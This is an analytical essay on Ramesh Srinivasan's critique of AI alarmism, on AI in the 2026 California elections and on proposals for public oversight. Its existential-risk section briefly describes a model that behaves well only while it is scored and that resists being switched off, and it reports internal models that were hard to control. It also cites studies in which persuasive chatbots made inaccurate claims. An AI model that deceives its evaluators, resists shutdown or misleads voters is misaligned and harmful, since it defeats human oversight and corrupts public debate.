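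Al Jazeera interviewed Ramesh Srinivasan on 24 September 2025 about the risks of a global digital divide in AI, according to his own list of appearances. Brookings reports that about 75% of the data-centre capacity under construction worldwide that month was in the United States. Models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, narrow this gap somewhat, but a university in Nairobi that adapts a DeepSeek model still needs chips to run it and inherits its Chinese developers' choices. On privacy, Srinivasan said that Chinese platforms depend on surveillance and that many American ones do "very much the exact same thing".

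### "Trauma branding" and the "Terminator complex"

At the end of the 2023 podcast interview, Brous asked how people could be more optimistic about a technology that was causing so much panic. Srinivasan replied by criticising two ways of talking about it. One was what he called "trauma branding", the message that everything is awful, the systems are all black boxes and nobody can do anything about them. He agreed with the criticisms behind this message, and had called ChatGPT a black box himself, but he rejected its conclusion because it leaves people powerless. He thought it would be irresponsible for a professor at a public university to spread the message.

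Srinivasan found the "Terminator complex" "even more annoying and more awful", by which he meant leading voices in technology who talk about AI as a future superspecies, as in the films. He said such talk "sells really well" and distracts from the lack of transparency and public audit, and from the economics of the technology. He also said it was "our choice" whether to take AI in that direction, and that many steps would have to come first. He has kept to this view. According to the abstract of his May 2024 talk at the re:publica conference, *The Limits of Calculation and Datafication*, common critiques of technology "tend to catastrophize".

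In Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru accuses AI companies of "a ploy for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suit them instead of facing liability under existing law. Srinivasan made no such accusation, and told Brous that he was not trying to vilify engineers or chief executives.

His claim that alarm leaves people powerless is doubtful as a general rule, though it is probably true when a frightening message gives them nothing to do. In the DLD interview he praised the founder of Patagonia for devoting the company's earnings to "the existential threats of climate change". Climate campaigners use such language to get people to act, and some people do. The Doomsday Clock has a similar purpose. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved it to 85 seconds to midnight on 27 January 2026, the closest ever, and named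 AI among the threats, according to UChicago News's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). Srinivasan was one of three guests when Al Jazeera discussed the decision. The Bulletin can also move the hands back, as it did in 1991, when it set them at 17 minutes to midnight after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals.

### The case for taking existential risk seriously

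Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The argument for it doesn't depend on AI hating people. Developers train a model by rewarding its behaviour, so a model that acts well only while it is being scored earns the same reward as one with the aims they intended. A model will also do better at almost any long task if nobody switches it off or takes away its computing power. If it were better than humans at research and hacking, people might notice the problem too late to correct it.

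Any of these steps could fail. Models may have no lasting aims of their own, or developers may learn to detect bad aims. But many people who know the technology well take the risk seriously. In May 2023, a month after Srinivasan spoke to Brous, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

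Srinivasan's remark that many steps would have to come first was reasonable in April 2023, but it is much less reassuring now. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, which have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

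Outsiders cannot judge how serious the failures were from employees' fears alone. They would need to see the tests, which is a reason to want the transparency Srinivasan asks for. In this case, worry about catastrophe draws attention to secrecy. It also helped produce California's SB 53, which passed in 2025 with the support of groups worried about catastrophic risk. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess such risks and to report serious incidents.

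The two sides still disagree about some remedies. Srinivasan admires open models because people everywhere can build on them. Someone who fears losing control of AI will point out that a developer can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Shared ownership wouldn't solve the problem either, since a cooperative could lose control of a model too.

### Do stories about extinction distract people?

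Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about distraction in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and were then asked how worried they were about various dangers.

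Participants worried much more about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate ones, which is evidence against the idea that frightening stories crowd out other worries.

This is good evidence against a simple version of Srinivasan's claim, but it doesn't settle whether such stories distract the people who set agendas. Even if a person can worry about two things at once, legislative committees have limited time and newspapers have limited space. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of years of coverage, and they did not test whether readers felt powerless.

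### The "Utopias" podcast

Srinivasan launched his podcast "Utopias" in February 2024, partly to counter alarm. Its web page advertises a "refreshing counter narrative to constant trauma-branding". He told Royer that his undergraduates have good reasons for their fatalism and want to know what they can do. His guests have included musicians, monks and politicians as well as people who study technology.

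Two of them approach the question of alarm differently. One is Sayash Kapoor, the co-author of *AI Snake Oil*. He argued that July in Singh and Kapoor (2025), *Beyond Superintelligence*, that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, whose effects will unfold over decades. Faster change could prove this forecast wrong. Srinivasan's objection to the "Terminator complex" is mainly about how such talk affects people, so it could be right even if Kapoor's forecast fails. The notes to Kapoor's episode, *Sayash Kapoor*, also list an essay by Joshua Kroll, "The Fallacy of Inscrutability", which argues that people can understand software through its purpose, design and results even when its inner workings are obscure. Srinivasan gives a similar reply to those who say it's all black boxes.

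The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared a Nobel prize in 2024, recorded an episode about big technology companies and AI in September 2025. In an interview for MIT Learn (2026), he argued that the direction of technology is not fixed, but that current incentives push AI towards automation and centralisation. He wants AI to create new tasks for workers instead. Srinivasan also insists that the direction is a choice, though he puts more weight on who owns the technology.

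The podcast also features people who warn about the dangers of AI. Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, appears in a 2026 episode that Srinivasan titled "Can We Still Make Humane Technology?" In 2023, Raskin opened a widely watched talk on AI by citing a survey in which half the researchers who responded put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more.

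## Autumn 2026: AI in elections and the call for public oversight

In the autumn of 2026 two California news organisations asked Srinivasan about AI in elections. Amos (2026) interviewed him for the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters in *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising*, published on 20 November. Asked whether campaigns were using more AI-generated images, he said, "Absolutely, that's true," and added that the president had put out plenty of them. But he was less worried about "AI slop", the cheap filler now found almost everywhere online, than about people using AI to create and promote something close to propaganda. According to UCLA's *How AI is reshaping California election advertising*, he also discussed how such messages might affect the 2028 elections. He wanted more oversight of social media platforms and AI companies, particularly of how personal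 data is used to target voters.

Three weeks earlier, on 29 October, the Los Angeles Times had quoted him in an article about Proposition 40, a ballot measure to tax the state's billionaires. Campaigns were paying social media stars to take sides. UCLA's *California’s billionaire tax battle heats up as paid influencers target voters* summarises him as saying that personalised feeds, AI and targeted messaging can show voters vastly different information, which makes it harder for them to reach a shared understanding of an issue. Opponents can answer a television advertisement because it is public, but a false claim sent to 5,000 selected phones may never reach anyone who would correct it.

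Proposition 40 lost, and Hong (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* that voters also passed Proposition 42, which could block future taxes on income and assets. The spending gap is good evidence that the two sides had unequal means, but it doesn't show that voters saw different facts. To find that out, researchers would need the platforms' records of what appeared in people's feeds.

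### How much AI advertising there was

The best figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track political advertising. Ridout and Franz (2026) reported a running total in early October, in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. By mid-October, the total for the 2025-26 election cycle had reached 220 ads, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, published a larger spending figure on 12 November, nine days after the vote, and credited it to the journalism institute Poynter. Much of the $50 million difference could come from the last three weeks of the campaign, when advertising is heaviest. But Deck doesn't explain the counting method, so the two totals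 may not be strictly comparable.

Wesleyan counts an ad if AI made any part of it, so an ordinary commercial with one synthetic background can add its whole airtime budget to the total. But researchers will miss ads whose AI content nobody notices. Deck also reports that spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level, which implies a 2024 figure of only about $60,000. The growth is real, but from such a small base, almost any serious use of the technology would have produced a huge multiple. The tracking firm AdImpact had projected $10.8 billion of political advertising for the whole cycle, so AI-made ads were probably less than 2% of it.

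About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Many were obvious fantasy. Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, appeared as Batman, and Steve Hilton, who ran for governor, fought as a gladiator. Both lost. Scher (2026) concludes in *The Defeat of Spencer Pratt Is a Defeat of AI Slop* that such videos get views but not votes. The two losses are weak evidence for that, since both men were Republicans running in heavily Democratic places and would probably have lost with any kind of advertising.

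A mailer in a San Diego suburb is closer to what worries Srinivasan. It showed a male school board candidate behind a desk and his female opponent working at a bake sale that never took place. A voter could easily mistake the bake sale image for a photograph, whereas the gladiator is obviously not real. Labels would help, but Rogelberg reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos in the October count had none. People may also stop believing things that are true. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans were already losing faith in the institutions that tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse.

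### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

None of these totals measures targeting, because a costly television ad mostly goes to everyone watching. Text messages offer better evidence of targeting. Javaid (2026), in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, describes campaign bots trained to sound like a candidate and hold personalised conversations with voters.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

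A conversation with GPT-4o was about 41% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. To test personalisation, the researchers gave some models details about the participant, including the person's reasons for their opinion, and trained others to adapt to such details. This added less than one percentage point of opinion change. Training and instructions aimed at persuasion mattered far more. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the best instructions, which told the model to fill its argument with facts and evidence, made them up to 27% more so. The strongest combination moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but nearly a third of its factual claims were inaccurate.

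Srinivasan seems right about propaganda but seems to put too much weight on personal data. A campaign with no data about a voter could still run a very persuasive chatbot, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less truthful. His proposed limits on data collection would do little about either problem.

Targeted messaging also includes choosing who gets which message, which Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test. Tappin and colleagues (2023) did, in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. When a campaign had a single policy to promote, matching messages to people made them at least 70% more persuasive on average than other strategies. The gain appeared mainly on one of two issues, and matching on more than one trait per person brought no further benefit. This suggests targeting can work, but a campaign may not need the detailed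 profiles that alarm Srinivasan. Both studies also paid people for their attention, whereas a voter can delete an unwanted text. In *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, Brumfiel (2026) reported in September that nobody knew whether AI ads would bring people to the polls.

Propaganda can also work without changing anyone's mind. In Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University discuss their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They traced the stories from social media to Google searches. Operations like this mostly try to change what people talk about. An experiment that compares people's opinions before and after they see propaganda would miss that effect, which is close to Srinivasan's worry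 about voters who no longer discuss the same things.

### What he asks for and what the law already requires

Srinivasan's demands since 2023 build on the digital bill of rights he proposed in 2020. He wants transparency, public audits, public input, limits on data collection, and a bill called the SAFE TECH Act. He also wants public universities and libraries to build alternatives. Some of these measures are already law, more of them in Europe than in California.

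A legislature can order a company to publish information, and a regulator or attorney general can sue it if it refuses. Since January 2026 California has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break it. Srinivasan complained in 2023 about the absence of source code, which would disclose much more than a summary.

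A California law in force since 2025 requires certain political advertisers to disclose when AI has generated or substantially altered their material. The state's Fair Political Practices Commission oversees it, CBS News reports. At least 29 states have some restriction on AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, but American free-speech law limits how far they can go. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two stricter California laws, one against deceptive election deepfakes and one requiring large platforms to remove or label them. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* points out that laws on deepfakes don't address how a chatbot describes the candidates to a voter who asks.

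Europe and California differ most on audits. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and assess the risks they pose to elections. They must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, which gives adults in the EU a legal right that Californians lack to switch off the kind of personalisation Srinivasan describes. But the audits fall short of public ones because each platform chooses its own auditor. The AI Act comes closer, since it lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do it. Under California's SB 53, the largest developers must explain how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any.

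Public input has even less legal backing. Citizens can comment on draft regulations, but neither California nor the EU gives them a say in how a company trains its model. Companies have voluntarily sought a little public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. The project resembles Srinivasan's earlier work designing databases with the communities that would use them, except that nothing obliged Anthropic to use the rules in a product.

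Europe also has the law that best fits his complaint about targeting. Since October 2025, targeting a political ad online in the EU has required the person's explicit consent to use their data for that purpose, and profiling by ethnicity, religion or political opinion is illegal. Google and Meta responded by stopping sales of political ads there. That ended a good deal of targeting, but it also took away a cheap way for unknown candidates to reach voters. California tries to limit the supply of personal data. Residents can use one state website to tell every registered data broker to delete what it holds on them, and since August 2026 the brokers have had to comply. But voter rolls are public records, and the state's main privacy law applies to businesses, so a campaign can keep its own files.

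Senators introduced the SAFE TECH Act in 2021, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would narrow Section 230 so that platforms could no longer use it as a defence in lawsuits over content they were paid to carry or over violations of civil rights law. It is poorly suited to the Proposition 40 campaign, because campaigns paid the influencers directly and a platform that only hosts such a post hasn't sold an advertisement. Narrowing Section 230 also wouldn't create a right to sue over political lies, most of which are legal. State disclosure rules suit influencers better. In August 2026 California lawmakers were considering penalties for influencers who hide campaign payments. Dustin Torreverde, a content creator, told Fortune (2026) that he favoured openness but feared that small creators couldn't afford the lawyers.

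### The universities as an alternative

Srinivasan's hope for public universities is more realistic than it may sound. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion parameters. They published its training methods and documented its data, which is the openness he wanted from OpenAI. Apertus is far less capable than the leading commercial models, but a public library could run a model like it for visitors without training one itself. SB 53 also calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the University of California might host, but the legislature still has to fund it. No law requires universities or libraries to do any of this.

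UC, by contrast, announced in November 2026 that it was buying OpenAI licences for all its students, faculty and staff. Greg Leazer, who teaches in the same field as Srinivasan at UCLA, told the Los Angeles Times that the purchase was "a significant new academic policy masquerading as a procurement issue". He also said that ChatGPT reduces learning and replaces the struggle of reading and writing with "homogenized slop". UCLA reprinted his remarks.

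UC has good reasons to buy a licence. Students already use these tools, and without a licence the richer ones pay for better versions. UC couldn't build anything as capable at a similar price. It is also large enough to ask for things a single student can't, such as limits on what OpenAI does with students' data or access for UC researchers. But Leazer's complaint is about who decided, and it applies to Srinivasan's proposal too. A public university can adopt a technology for hundreds of thousands of people without asking them, much as a company can.

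Universities depend on the industry in other ways too. UCLA's engineering school opened a $125 million semiconductor hub in 2026 with partners that include Meta and Broadcom, according to Daily Bruin's *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026). Such money makes it harder to treat the university as an independent rival to the companies or a neutral auditor of them, although Srinivasan's career shows that it doesn't prevent anyone from criticising Meta.

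### Who should do the overseeing

The obvious objection to public oversight is that legislatures are slow. Srinivasan concedes much of this, since he calls Congress dysfunctional himself. A law about chatbots can be out of date before it takes effect, and the EU has already delayed until December 2027 the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, including systems meant to influence how people vote. States have moved faster, but a campaign that texts voters in ten states may face ten sets of rules. Srinivasan's best reply is that some requirements remain useful as the technology changes, such as disclosing who paid for a message, which doesn't depend on which model wrote it.

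I find the danger of misuse harder to answer.

 

Officials who can inspect a platform for propaganda can also use that power against their opponents, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how a government may treat a company that refuses it. Governments can also stop looking for propaganda, and Jackson says Washington has dismantled much of its capacity to monitor foreign influence operations. Divided control helps with both problems. For example, no more than three of the five members of California's Fair Political Practices Commission may belong to the same party, and courts can review what it does. Money is also a problem for any public process. If voters had to approve limits on AI companies, the companies could outspend the other side, as the billionaires did over Proposition 40.

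Srinivasan also uses "democratic" for several different arrangements, which would have different effects on a company that sells texting bots to campaigns. If it were regulated, it would remain private, but a state agency would tell it which data it may use. If it were publicly owned, elected officials would run it, which would be alarming at election time because they would control a tool for persuading voters. If its workers had a vote, they might refuse a client they disliked, but the voters who receive the texts would have no more say than before. For elections, regulation by an independent body looks by far the safest.

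The case for self-regulation is stronger in this field than Srinivasan allows. American courts stop the state from banning most false political speech, but a company is free to refuse to produce it. OpenAI's October 2025 rules, for instance, barred people from using its products for political campaigning. A company can also change its rules quickly, and its engineers know the system better than any inspector. But it can drop a rule as quickly as it adopted it, and its rules bind only its own customers. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely downloadable model to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so a campaign that OpenAI turns away could use a model like that instead.

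Some company leaders now use language close to Srinivasan's. In November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He distinguished between an AI governing society and one completing a task, such as driving a car. Srinivasan would want to know which democratic processes he means. Amodei was talking about people keeping authority over machines, which a company could ensure while its founders still made all the decisions. Srinivasan's proposals would give people outside the company the power to overrule the founders.
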